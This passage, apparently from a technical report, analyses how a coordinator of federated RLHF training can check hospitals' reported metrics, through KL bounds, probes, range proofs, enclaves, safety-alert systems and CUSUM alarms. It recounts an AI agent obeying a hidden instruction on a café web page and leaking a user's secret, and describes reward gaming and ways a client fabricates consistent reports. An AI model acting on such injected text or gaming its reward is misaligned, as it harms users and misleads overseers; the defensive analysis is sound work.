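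| Training choice | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Several updates per batch | The reward part stops cancelling after the first update |
| Equal weight per token, or division by a fixed length | The reward part depends on answer lengths |
| β set to zero | The loss is about zero, whatever the KL |
| KL penalty in the reward | The loss is about zero, because the penalty cancels along with the reward |
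| Different weights for different prompts | The loss is β times a weighted KL, not the plain average |

These are ordinary settings. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training (2025)* finds that standard GRPO artificially lengthens answers, especially incorrect ones, and proposes a corrected variant. TRL no longer divides the loss by each answer's length by default, and Hugging Face describes leaving out the KL term as common practice. According to nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the KL loss is off by default and users have to turn it on for GRPO. Guo and colleagues' design uses the prompt weights in the last row. The coordinator therefore has to collect each client's training configuration before it can call a mismatch suspicious.

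Clients with any of these settings can still report the mean relative score. A Manning book chapter recommends it as a sanity check because it should stay near zero by construction. The check would reveal a programming error but little else.

DPO allows a different check. Call β times the difference between the two answers' gains the margin. The loss for one pair is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which curves upward, so the average loss can't be lower than the loss at the average margin:

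mean loss ≥ log(1 + e^(−mean margin))

A mean margin of 1.0 implies a loss of at least 0.313. The loss can be much higher, because badly ranked pairs raise it more than well-ranked pairs lower it. If half the margins are 3 and half are −1, the mean is still 1.0 but the loss is 0.681.

The share of correctly ranked pairs gives a second minimum for the loss. Each pair with a margin of zero or less has a loss of at least 0.693, so a client that ranks 90% of its pairs correctly must have an average loss of at least 0.069. Both minimums apply only to the standard DPO loss, and variants that allow for mislabelled pairs need different ones.

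### Changes between rounds

A client that reports consistent numbers within each round may still report an implausible history. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, test this with reported losses. Their server computes

relative change = |new loss − old loss| / old loss

and flags a client if the change is very large, or if it is very small while the loss is still high. A flagged client keeps a reduced weight for several rounds, which stops it from alternating between false and honest reports. With five clients and a penalty factor of 0.1, for example, its share of the update falls from 20% to 2.4%.

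The experiment used handwritten digits and five clients, one of which misreported its loss. After 20 rounds, the model reached an accuracy of 0.84 with the defence and 0.41 without it. The result is hard to interpret because ordinary federated averaging doesn't use reported losses, so a false loss alone can't damage the model. Bhaskar and colleagues describe no other change to the client's training that would explain the low accuracy. They also don't report a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

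Nobody seems to have measured how often any of these checks catches misreported metrics in federated RLHF. The closest measured rates come from *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), in which clients checked whether a dishonest server had sent them manipulated models to extract their data. The clients caught every attack, but in one ten-client set-up the false alarm rate reached 0.339, mainly because of the loss analysis. At that rate, if false alarms were independent, five honest clients would produce at least one false alarm in 87% of rounds. Most of the tested set-ups had far lower rates.

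Loss trends would be even less reliable for GRPO. In the forum user's log, the KL, and therefore the loss, rose by about 50% during healthy training, so a rule that flagged changes above 30% would have raised a false alarm. Gaps in participation also make trends less reliable, because a client that skips six rounds compares its new result with one from a much older model.

The amount of random variation is harder to fake than the trend. *FRIDA* (2024) looks for free riders, which are clients that send updates without doing the training. It estimates the mix of labels behind each client's updates and flags clients whose estimates vary either more or less between rounds than those of honest clients.

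A coordinator can apply the same idea to reported rewards. Hospital D scores 100 messages but claims 1,000, so its reported rewards should scatter by about 0.03 around their trend instead of 0.01. Over 11 rounds, chance would almost never make an honest hospital's reports vary that much, although a changing mix of patients might. A hospital whose gain rises by exactly 0.01 every round is also suspicious, because sampling error alone should make its reports uneven.

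The minimum-KL formula also works between rounds. If a client reports the KL between the model it received and the model it returns, its reward on fixed messages can't have changed by more than the square root of half that value. *FedKL* (Xie and Song, 2022) uses similar results from older reinforcement learning theory to limit how far clients' models drift from the shared one. But those bounds allow for actions that affect many later steps. With advantages of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each step count 1% less than the one before, the allowance is 39,600 times the KL. The limit for whole drafts is far tighter because each draft earns a single reward.

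### The size of the update

If the coordinator can see individual updates, it can compare them with the reported rewards. A client that returns the model unchanged can't report a real improvement from its local training, so any difference between its rewards before and after training must come from sampling.

A partial match between reward spread and update size is more common than such a clear contradiction. Guo and colleagues found that GRPO left over 96.2% of weights unchanged, and that clients with larger reward standard deviations changed more weights. They observed this in one run with five clients, so if a client reports a large spread and changes almost no weights, that is a reason to ask about its configuration, but hardly a reason to exclude it.

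If all of a client's answers to each prompt earn the same reward, the client gets no learning signal from them. Without a KL penalty, its update should then be zero. But some optimisers still shrink weights slightly or carry over earlier updates, so the coordinator needs to know the settings.

### What survives averaging

Secure aggregation gives the coordinator only totals, but the main relations still hold for averages over clients.

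| Check | One client | Average over clients |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum KL | KL ≥ 2 × gain² | Same formula |
| Maximum KL | KL ≤ gain / β | Same formula, with the smallest β if they differ |
| Reward spread | Standard deviation ≤ √(m(1 − m)) | Same formula |
| GRPO loss | Loss = β × KL per token | Same if β is common; otherwise between the smallest and largest β times the KL |
| DPO loss | Loss ≥ log(1 + e^(−margin)) | Same formula, even if β differs |

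The equations and the maximum-KL limit are linear, so if they hold for each client, they also hold for the clients' averages. The same is true of the other formulas because of the direction in which they curve. For example, two clients with gains of 0 and 0.4 need KLs of at least 0 and 0.32, so their average KL must be at least 0.16. This is above the 0.08 that the formula requires for their average gain of 0.2.

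If an average breaks a limit, at least one report must be wrong or one assumption must have failed. An average within the limit doesn't show that every report is possible, because reports from honest clients can mask an impossible one. Suppose one hospital reports an impossible gain of 0.40 with a KL of 0.02, while four others report gains of 0.05 with KLs of 1. The average gain is 0.12, well below the limit of 0.63 for the average KL of 0.80.

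Both averages must also cover the same clients with the same weights. Suppose four hospitals have models identical to the reference and the fifth has a gain of 0.50 and a KL of 0.60. If the fifth hospital's KL report gets lost, the average gain is 0.10 and the average KL is zero. Those two averages would be impossible over the same clients, even though every report was accurate.

### Allowing for noise

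Sampling error widens every limit. With a standard error of 0.01, a reported gain of 0.20 could easily come from a true gain of 0.19, which needs a KL divergence of only 0.072 nats instead of 0.08. The reported KL has its own error. Mroueh's finite-sample version of the limit includes a Rényi divergence that clients would also have to report, so ordinary standard errors are more practical.

Privacy noise affects some checks much more than others. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 messages from different patients and adds local Laplace noise at ε = 1 to each metric.

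The minimum-KL check depends most on the clipping range. The hospitals' specification clips each draft's KL to 0–50 nats, so the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.071 nats. If a hospital reports a KL of 0.02 nats with a gain of 0.20, the KL is 0.06 nats too low, which is less than one standard deviation. Clipping at 5 nats would cut the noise to 0.007 nats, and the same report would be between five and six standard errors too low, leaving aside the KL's sampling error. But a hospital that clips at 5 nats can't use that KL value to monitor a drift of 10 nats, so it would need to release two KL values and use some of its privacy budget on each.

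The spread check still works if the hospital reports the mean of the squared rewards instead of the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.5 at a mean of 0.9 implies a mean square of 1.06, which is 0.16 above the limit, while the noise in the comparison is only 0.002.

The GRPO loss check doesn't work because the noise is larger than the loss. If β is 0.05 and the KL divergence is 2 nats over 500 tokens, the expected loss is 0.0002. Even if one patient could change the total loss by at most 1, the noise in the mean would be 0.0014, seven times the expected loss.

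Client software can avoid this problem by running the checks on exact numbers before it adds noise. That would catch wrong units and faulty scripts without reducing privacy. It wouldn't stop a dishonest hospital, which could alter the software or its inputs.

### Five invented hospitals

Suppose five hospitals use GRPO with a β of 0.05, one update per batch and drafts of exactly 500 tokens. They subtract each group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the penalty stays on the same scale as the reward. The reference model's reward is 0.50 at each hospital, the standard deviations are within-group averages that need no small-sample correction, and nobody adds privacy noise.

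| Hospital | Mean reward | Gain, last round and now | Standard deviation | KL per draft | Loss | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.68 | 0.16, 0.18 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.00020 | 4% |
| Wrong unit | 0.68 | 0.16, 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.00020 | 4% |
| Careless liar | 0.90 | 0.05, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00020 | 0% |
| Careful liar | 0.69 | 0.17, 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.2 | 0.00022 | 4% |
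| Gamed reward | 0.70 | 0.18, 0.20 | 0.28 | 3.0 | 0.00030 | 4% |

The coordinator flags any change in gain above 0.10 between rounds. It also flags any hospital that reports varied rewards but changed no weights. The next table shows the limit or prediction for each hospital, with failures in capitals.

| Hospital | Minimum KL | Maximum KL | Largest standard deviation | Loss predicted from KL | Change between rounds | Update size |
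|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.065, pass | 3.6, pass | 0.47, pass | 0.00020, pass | Pass | Pass |
| Wrong unit | 0.065, FAIL | 3.6, pass | 0.47, pass | 0.0000004, FAIL | Pass | Pass |
| Careless liar | 0.32, FAIL | 8.0, pass | 0.30, FAIL | 0.00001, FAIL | FAIL | FAIL |
| Careful liar | 0.072, pass | 3.8, pass | 0.46, pass | 0.00022, pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gamed reward | 0.080, pass | 4.0, pass | 0.46, pass | 0.00030, pass | Pass | Pass |

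The hospital with the wrong unit is easy to help. Its loss is 500 times the predicted value, and a draft is 500 tokens long, so it must have reported the KL per token. A KL reported in bits instead of nats would be harder to notice. The reported value would be 2.89 instead of 2.0, which is well within the allowed range, and the only sign of the error would be a loss that differs from the predicted value by a factor of 1.44.

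If the coordinator received only averages, it would see a gain of 0.23, a KL of 1.46 nats, a mean reward of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.34, which satisfy both KL limits and the limit on spread. Only the loss check would reveal a problem, because the average loss is 0.000224 and the loss expected from the KL is 0.000146. The check would not show which hospital caused the difference, which is small enough that even central privacy noise at ε = 1 would hide it.

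### Invented but consistent numbers

The hospital that lied carefully had a true gain of 0.02 but reported 0.19. It picked a KL between 0.072 and 3.8, then multiplied that KL by β and divided by 500 to get a matching loss. The formulas are all public, so this takes a minute with a calculator. The hospital trained just enough to send an ordinary update and added random variation to its reports from round to round. More checks between self-reported numbers wouldn't help much, because the hospital could calculate matching values for those too.

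All the reports from the hospital with the gamed reward are correct. Its scoring program overrates apologetic drafts, so training produced more of them. The limits apply to whatever reward the client measured, whether or not that reward tracks quality. At the optimum of the penalised objective, overrating an answer by 0.1 multiplies its probability by e^(0.1/β) relative to answers that the program scores correctly. That is a factor of 7.4 when β is 0.05 and 148 when β is 0.02. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the loss in true reward depends on such exponential terms, which is why a weak penalty makes gaming so much worse.

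A small KL limits the damage if the client reports it truthfully. The minimum-KL formula holds for falls as well as rises, and for any score between 0 and 1, including a quality score that nobody has measured. If the KL on a set of messages is 0.02 nats, the average quality of the drafts on those messages can't have changed by more than 0.10. At the 3 nats in the gamed hospital's report, the formula doesn't limit the change. Even at 0.02 nats, the guarantee covers only the average, so a model could still fail completely on the one message in 100 that asks for help with self-harm.

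## Checking reports against evidence the client does not control

To catch a hospital that invents consistent numbers, the coordinator needs evidence that the hospital didn't produce. The model is the easiest source, because the coordinator usually has a copy and can run it. Cryptographic proofs, protected hardware at the hospital and automated review of the drafts can add to this, but they all start from data that the hospital holds.

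### Running the coordinator's own prompts

The coordinator writes a few hundred probe prompts, generates drafts with the shared model, and applies the same refusal classifier and KL estimator that the hospitals use. The prompts contain no patient data, so the coordinator's staff can also read the drafts.

Suppose the shared model refuses 160 of 400 probes about high doses of medicines, or 40%. One hospital tests the same model on 400 of its own high-dose messages and reports a refusal rate of 22%. The gap of 18 percentage points is 5.6 times its standard error of 3.2 points, far too large to be chance.

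The hospital may still be telling the truth. Perhaps all the probes are about exceeding a maximum dose, while 60% of the hospital's high-dose messages come from patients checking a dose their doctor prescribed. If the model refuses 40% of messages about exceeding the maximum and 10% of those about a prescribed dose, the hospital would truthfully report a refusal rate of 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10%, or 22%.

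The coordinator can test this explanation by writing probes of both kinds and asking the hospital to report a separate rate for each. Any mix of the two kinds gives an overall rate between 10% and 40%, so a report of 5% would need a different explanation, such as a third kind of message that no probe covers.

KL divergence is harder to compare. If the coordinator measures 4 nats per draft on 400-token drafts and a hospital reports 10 nats on 500-token drafts, the extra length explains only 1 nat of the 6-nat difference. The hospital's report could still be accurate, even well above the probe value, because training tends to change a model most on the kind of text it trained on.

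To remove differences between prompts, the coordinator can send its probes to the hospitals and have them report results on those too. With the same model and no randomness in generation, the hospitals' numbers should almost match the coordinator's. A hospital that still runs last round's model or an old classifier, or that reports KL in bits, would be easy to spot. But a dishonest hospital can process the probes correctly and lie about its private messages, so this test mostly finds mistakes.

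If the coordinator can see individual updates, it can run the model that each hospital sends back. Suppose the hospitals share a scoring program and the coordinator scores drafts for 1,000 synthetic patient messages. The results for three of the invented hospitals from the consistency checks might look like this.

| Hospital | Reported reward gain | Gain on synthetic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.18 | 0.12 |
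| Careful liar | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Gamed reward | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Synthetic messages differ from real ones, so losing some of the reported gain is normal. The careful liar loses almost all of it, which arithmetic on its own reports could not reveal. The hospital with the gamed reward still appears to do well because the same scoring program overrates apologies here too. But because no patient wrote the messages, clinicians anywhere can read these drafts and judge them by a different standard.

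The coordinator should keep these probes secret and replace them regularly, because a client that knows them can train on them. It cannot rely on this check when hospitals keep their adapters, because a hospital could answer the probes with a different model from the one its patients use.

Access to the internal computation allows closer checks. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) studied training in which each worker runs only some of a model's layers. They placed trusted verifiers between the workers to compare every activation and gradient with a running average. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights with up to 176 workers, and the verifiers detected tampering with F1 scores consistently above 90%. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, the verifiers caught strong attacks more often than weak ones. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that undetected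 tampering has a negligible effect on convergence.

That guarantee is less reassuring for hospitals, since a model can stop refusing rare self-harm requests while its loss barely changes. SENTINEL also needs an initial period with only honest workers and an honest majority for each group of layers. Its verifiers see activations, and Fan and Wang reconstructed clients' inputs from activations.

### Proving that a hidden number is in range

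With a range proof, a hospital can show that a number lies within agreed limits without revealing the number. The hospital first sends a cryptographic commitment, which hides its refusal count but prevents the hospital from changing the count later. For a count out of 400 messages, it then proves that the count is at least 0 and at most 400.

1. The count fits in nine binary digits. The hospital proves that each hidden digit equals its own square, which is true only of 0 and 1, so the count must be between 0 and 511.
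2. The result of 400 minus the count also fits in nine binary digits. This rules out counts above 400, for which the result would be negative.

A further proof shows that the masked number the hospital submits for secure aggregation was made from the committed count. Without this proof, the hospital could commit to one count, prove facts about it, and submit a different one.

A range proof would block the 995 that hospital B submitted to lower the total. But it would accept B's other false count, 5 refusals instead of 35, because both numbers are in range. Raising the minimum to 10 would limit how far B could understate its count, but it would also reject an honest hospital whose model refused 8 of 400 messages.

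A client can also use cryptography to prove that its result follows from a stated computation. Cryptographers turn the program into many small equations, and the client proves that it knows hidden inputs that satisfy all of them. For a refusal count, the inputs could be 400 labels, each 0 or 1, which need only a few hundred equations. Proofs about arithmetic this simple can be practical, as WillowFold's short proof shows.

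Proving that the model wrote the drafts takes much more computation. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so 1,000 drafts of 500 tokens require about 4 quadrillion. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes cryptographic proofs of model inference as orders of magnitude slower than its own approach, which relies on protected hardware. A hospital could therefore prove today that its refusal rate follows from its labels, but proving that the labels describe real drafts still takes too much computation.

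Even a complete proof would start from messages the hospital supplied. If the hospital invented 400 patients who asked only about appointment times, the proof would still be valid, but the refusal rate would not be evidence about the real patients.

### Attested code on the client's machine

The enclaves described earlier ran on the server to reassure clients. A hospital can use the same hardware to prove to the coordinator which program computed a metric.

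Schnabl and colleagues designed their system for a company that wants to prove its model's benchmark score without revealing the weights, and an auditor who wants to keep the test questions secret.

1. An enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. It issues an attestation, signed with the hardware vendor's secret key, that links this encryption key to the software. Both parties check it.
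2. The company encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the measurement.
4. The enclave publishes the score in a public log, along with hashes of the model, the program and the questions. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
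5. Users can later send prompts to an enclave that loads the model only if its hash matches the log. Each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the audited model and its score.

The last step would help with hospitals that keep their adapters, because a hospital could not pass the test with one model and serve patients with another.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to 4 bits per weight to fit it into memory, but the comparison on a graphics processor (GPU) used the uncompressed model. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

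| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic output rate | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave hardly changed the scores. Accuracy differed by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance with 500 prompts. The gap from the GPU scores was larger, but most of it comes from the compression and a shorter context, so the score measures the compressed model and only approximates the original's.

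Per token, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. A hospital generating 1,000 drafts of 500 tokens each would pay $29 instead of $0.60, which is affordable. Time is a bigger problem, because one enclave machine would need more than three days for this work and the GPU about 40 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to a factor of around 5.

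The coordinator can require an attestation containing the hashes of the shared model from round 12, scorer 3 and the agreed metric program. This prevents many honest mistakes, including stale models and wrong units, and stops the client that lies carefully from reporting 0.19 without running the program.

In the original design, the auditor supplies the questions and has no reason to make them easy. Here the hospital being audited supplies the messages, so it could select easy ones or write its own. The attestation would record the hash of whatever file the hospital used, which identifies the file but doesn't show where the messages came from.

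A private reward function has a similar weakness. Its hash can show that the hospital used the same function every round, but not whether that function scores responses well. A function that overrates apologies would still pass the check. If the coordinator doesn't fix the hash in advance, the hospital could also replace the function with one that gives extra points for a phrase the trained model often uses.

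A hospital could even run the genuine program on genuine messages 20 times, with a different sample each time, and submit only the best result. If the standard error is 0.01, this would inflate the reward gain by about 0.019 on average. The coordinator can prevent this by having the hospital commit to the month's full set of messages before sending it the random number that the enclave uses to draw the sample.

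The hospital could still leave out awkward messages before it commits. To detect this, the coordinator could ask the company that runs the hospital's messaging service how many messages arrived. If that company also signed each message on arrival, the enclave could reject invented ones. Schnabl and colleagues did not build either check, and both work only if the company has no reason to help the hospital cheat.

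### Reviewing the content and releasing only an alert

Instead of asking for a metric, the coordinator could have a program read the drafts inside the protected environment and report only the type of problem it finds. AI companies have begun doing this with their business customers' prompts.

In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for customers who don't allow OpenAI to keep their prompts or the model's responses. Earlier safety checks for these customers examined one interaction at a time, which can miss a pattern that spans several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from OpenAI's briefing in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, about what security tools can detect.

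The new system reviews related interactions together. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in an option that OpenAI was still developing, in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that the customer controls. If the automated review finds a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate it in its own records, and can share content if it wants to appeal. As the one exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

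OpenAI began the rollout in September, but only a small group of companies had access in late November, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report.

Federated training could borrow the idea of having a program examine the drafts themselves while the hospital keeps the evidence. The program could flag weakened refusals or an attacker's phrase that the hospital's own metrics leave out. But OpenAI knows that each response it reviews is real because it runs the model that answers its customers. A hospital generates its drafts on its own machines, so the coordinator lacks that assurance. The coordinator would need an enclave that both generates and reviews the drafts, and would still depend on the hospital for the messages.

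The alerts also reveal information. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's white paper from September limits the signals released by each review, but that the total disclosed over many reviews is still an open problem. If alerts have 8 categories and 4 severity levels, each review has 33 possible results, including "no alert", and can reveal about 5 bits. Reviewing 1,000 drafts in each of 12 rounds could then release up to about 60,000 bits, enough for roughly 1,200 words of plain text.

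An honest review would release far less than the full capacity, because almost every result would be "no alert", but a faulty or malicious program could use all of it. Monitoring training rarely requires an alert for each draft. If the enclave released only the total for each of the 32 alert types, 12 rounds would release under 4,000 bits, and the enclave could add differential privacy noise to the totals.

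### Recording every release

CORDE, the system that Shiina and colleagues built, lets users inspect a record of each release of their data from an enclave, but it doesn't limit what may be released. Before sending any data derived from a user's prompts to the provider or another company, the software writes the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason to a log that runs in a second enclave. It sends the data only after the log confirms that it has stored the record.

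Each user's records have consecutive numbers, so a missing one leaves a gap. When a user asks for the records, the log returns a signed statement of the latest number, which prevents the provider from showing an old copy. The provider could also keep two logs and try to show users the wrong one. To rule this out, the first enclave identifies the log it writes to, and the user checks that the records carry that log's signature.

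In a demonstration, a user gave an AI agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent obeyed. Its answer gave only the opening hours. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the user could see it because the log contained the outgoing request with the secret in it.

Shiina and colleagues measured how much time the log added on 723 tasks in which an agent used simulated apps. The average task took 154.34 seconds with the log and 153.66 without it, an increase of 0.44%. Both versions ran in protected hardware, so this increase comes from the records alone. Each record took about 43 milliseconds. All 13,402 requests the apps received matched a record in the log. The model had 32 billion weights and ran on a GPU with built-in protection, which suggests that the memory limits of the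 2025 audit prototype are no longer a serious obstacle for models of this size.

In federated training, such a log would protect the hospital from the coordinator. The hospital could check that the enclave released only the agreed metrics and that nobody ran extra queries, which would use up the patients' privacy budget. Five hospitals that release four metrics in each of 12 rounds would produce only 240 records. The log would not help the coordinator detect invented messages, because it records what left the enclave and not whether the input was true.

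CORDE would also need changes before it could give individual patients the same control. It tracks which user each value came from and doesn't handle data that combine several users, such as an average over 1,000 patients, so as built it would have to treat the hospital as the user.

### The case against trusting the hardware

Schnabl and colleagues cite published side channels, active attacks and a memory attack on protected hardware, and their design still requires everyone to trust the vendor. A hospital that computes its own metrics is especially well placed to attack the hardware, because it may have the machine in its building for years. If it succeeded, its forged attestation would look just like a genuine one, and the coordinator would trust a false number more than if it had come in an unattested report.

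The attestation identifies the firmware and software, so the coordinator can reject flawed versions, but only after someone discovers the flaw and makes it public. Requiring attestations from two vendors' hardware is a stronger defence, because a forger would have to break both. Schnabl and colleagues warn that this weakens secrecy, since a flaw in either system can leak the data. That risk matters less when the machines stay in the hospital, which already holds the messages and the shared model.

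Hospital B's false report earned it €30,000, which is hardly enough to justify attacking a processor when choosing easy messages would achieve the same result for free. For most dishonest clients, the input is a more attractive target than the hardware, so the coordinator should work on how the enclave gets its messages before paying for a second vendor.

### Too much disclosure, or too little

Privacy critics can object that automated review makes surveillance routine. For example, the hospital might agree to eight categories of alert, and a software update might then add a ninth. To contest an alert, the hospital may have to show the coordinator patient messages, which pressures it to give up the secrecy that the system promised. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates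 among the challenges.

Attestation and a log are part of the answer. An update changes the program's hash, so the hospital can refuse to run the new version until somebody has reviewed it. For appeals, Shiina and colleagues had a second AI agent investigate the café leak inside the enclave. It read the saved conversation, identified the web page's instruction as the cause, and sent the provider a short report that left out the secret. This worked in one staged case with synthetic data. A disputed medical reply would be harder to investigate, and the hospital would have to trust the investigating model's judgement.

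Others argue that an alert alone gives the overseer too little information. In August 2026, Anthropic required business customers of its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days. Axios quotes the company as calling this "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". A coordinator that receives only an alert can't examine the drafts to find out what caused it, or notice a problem that the review program isn't designed to detect.

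By November Anthropic had changed its approach. Business Standard's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* describes a system in which customers must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but can store this data in their own cloud and hold the encryption keys instead of leaving it with Anthropic. Anthropic's software scans the stored data periodically. If it finds a problem, the customer gets the details and Anthropic gets an alert without access to the data.

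Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), made a similar distinction in August. He argued that the two companies differed over who should hold the evidence, and that systems like OpenAI's shift investigation to the customer. He considered the design feasible and verification the difficult part. For hospitals, this shift is acceptable when an alert points to an honest mistake, because the hospital wants to find the cause. If the hospital is under suspicion, it would be investigating its own conduct, so the coordinator should have the right to send in an independent auditor.

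### Comparing the checks

The overheads below come from the experiments and worked examples above. None of the experiments tested these checks on misreported metrics in federated training, so the entries for what each check catches and misses are inferred from how it works.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost | What leaves the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on the shared model | Changes in refusals or drift on the topics that the probes cover | Which client caused them; failures on other topics | Writing and running a few hundred prompts | Nothing new |
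| Probes on each client's update | Invented improvements; gamed rewards, if people read the drafts | Problems that appear only on private messages | One test run per client | The individual update |
| Range proof | Impossible values | False values within the range | Extra computation for every report | Only the fact that the value is in range |
| Proof of computation | Results that don't follow from the inputs | Invented or selected inputs | Small for sums; orders of magnitude slower than enclaves for running a model | The result and the proof |
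| Attested metric code | Wrong programs, models and units; typed-in results | Selected inputs; gamed rewards; broken hardware | About 48 times the GPU cost in the 2025 prototype | The result and hashes of the inputs |
| Automated review with limited alerts | Problems in the drafts that the metrics leave out | Anything the review program doesn't look for; selected inputs | Running a second model on every draft | Alert categories and severities, or their totals |
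| Log of releases | Undeclared releases of the client's data | False inputs | 43 milliseconds per release in CORDE's test | Nothing beyond the releases it records |

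## Setting alarm thresholds and responding to an alarm

Most of these checks take too many resources to run on every report, so the coordinator needs a rule for choosing which readings to investigate. The rule compares each new reading with a baseline, meaning the metric's usual level and variation.

### Baselines and fixed limits

The coordinator can take the baseline from early rounds for a metric that should stay level, such as the refusal rate within a prompt category. Reward and KL divergence rise in healthy training, so the coordinator has to compare them with their recent trend. Each client also needs its own baseline. When reward spreads differ as much as Guo and colleagues found, a common limit would constantly flag some honest clients and never flag others.

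A client that has misreported since round 1 will match its own baseline, so the coordinator should also run probe prompts during the baseline rounds.

A common rule raises an alarm when a reading is more than 3 standard errors from the baseline. If errors are normally distributed, chance alone produces such a reading 0.27% of the time, or once in 370 readings, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistics software company SigmaXL. A phone maker that collects four metrics over 50 rounds has 200 readings, so it should expect 0.54 false alarms and has a 42% chance of at least one. Widening the limit to 3.7 standard errors cuts that chance to about 4% but misses more real changes.

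These figures assume that the coordinator knows the standard error. If the coordinator instead estimates both the level and the spread from ten early readings, the same limit produces nearly four false alarms in 200 readings, because an estimate of the spread from ten readings is often too low.

### Detecting a slow fall

A limit on single readings ignores all earlier ones, so it is slow to reveal a small, lasting change. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the shortfalls:

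new sum = max(0, old sum + fall below baseline − 0.5)

Each fall in the metric is measured in standard errors, and the alarm goes off when the running sum of these falls reaches 5. Subtracting 0.5 from each fall before adding it keeps the sum near zero while the metric varies around its baseline.

Suppose an assistant normally refuses 90% of harmful requests, and each round's reading has a standard error of 1 point. The true rate then falls by 0.1 points a round for ten rounds and stays at 89%. If every reading equalled the true rate, the sum would start growing in round 6 and reach 5 in round 17. The fixed limit is 87%, so only random error could push a reading below it. The first such reading would take about 50 rounds on average, with about a 22% chance of it coming by round 17.

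The statistics software company JMP publishes the average number of readings before each kind of alarm. Its CUSUM uses the same 0.5 and 5 but detects rises as well as falls.

| Lasting shift, in standard errors | Fixed limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The fixed limit is slightly faster for large, sudden changes, so a coordinator might run both tests and accept more false alarms. The CUSUM is also more sensitive to a bad baseline. A baseline averaged over 16 rounds has a standard error of 0.25 on this scale. If the baseline is off by that much, the CUSUM treats the error as a lasting shift and raises a false alarm every 139 readings on average, instead of every 465.

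*Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) describes the general version, which adds up the logarithm of the ratio of each reading's likelihood after the change to its likelihood before. A threshold of log γ guarantees an average of at least γ readings before a false alarm. The delay in detecting a change is then roughly log γ divided by the KL divergence between the two distributions of readings. For normally distributed readings and a fall of 1 standard error, that divergence is 0.5, so a threshold of 6.9 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 readings before a false alarm and gives a delay of about 14 readings.

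Their private version could save much of the privacy budget. An enclave would hold the exact readings and release only the alarm, after adding Laplace noise to the sum every round and to the threshold once. The whole run up to the alarm uses a single ε, provided that each phone reports in only one round. With 1,000 phones and ε = 1, in the refusal example from the noise calculations, the noise in the sum would have a standard deviation of about 0.9. But the proven guarantee is cautious, so guaranteeing 370 readings before a false alarm would take a threshold of almost 15. A fall of 1 standard error would then go unnoticed for about 30 rounds. Engineers would also have no readings to examine after an alarm.

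*Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) extends the method to several streams by summing their separate CUSUMs. This suits a fault that affects an unknown subset of regions or phone models.

### How many alarms point to misconduct

An alarm shows that a reading is unusual but not why. Suppose 1,000 clinics each send 20 readings. The alarm flags 60% of the 10 clinics that misreport, 30% of the 20 with a gamed reward, 80% of the 30 with a software or unit fault, and 50% of the 20 whose patients' messages have changed. It also flags 5.3% of the other 920 clinics by chance.

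| Clinics | Total | Marked at first | After software checks | After a repeat measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreport | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gamed reward | 20 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Software or unit fault | 30 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Changed patient messages | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nothing wrong | 920 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Share that misreported or gamed | 3% | 13% | 17% | 55% |

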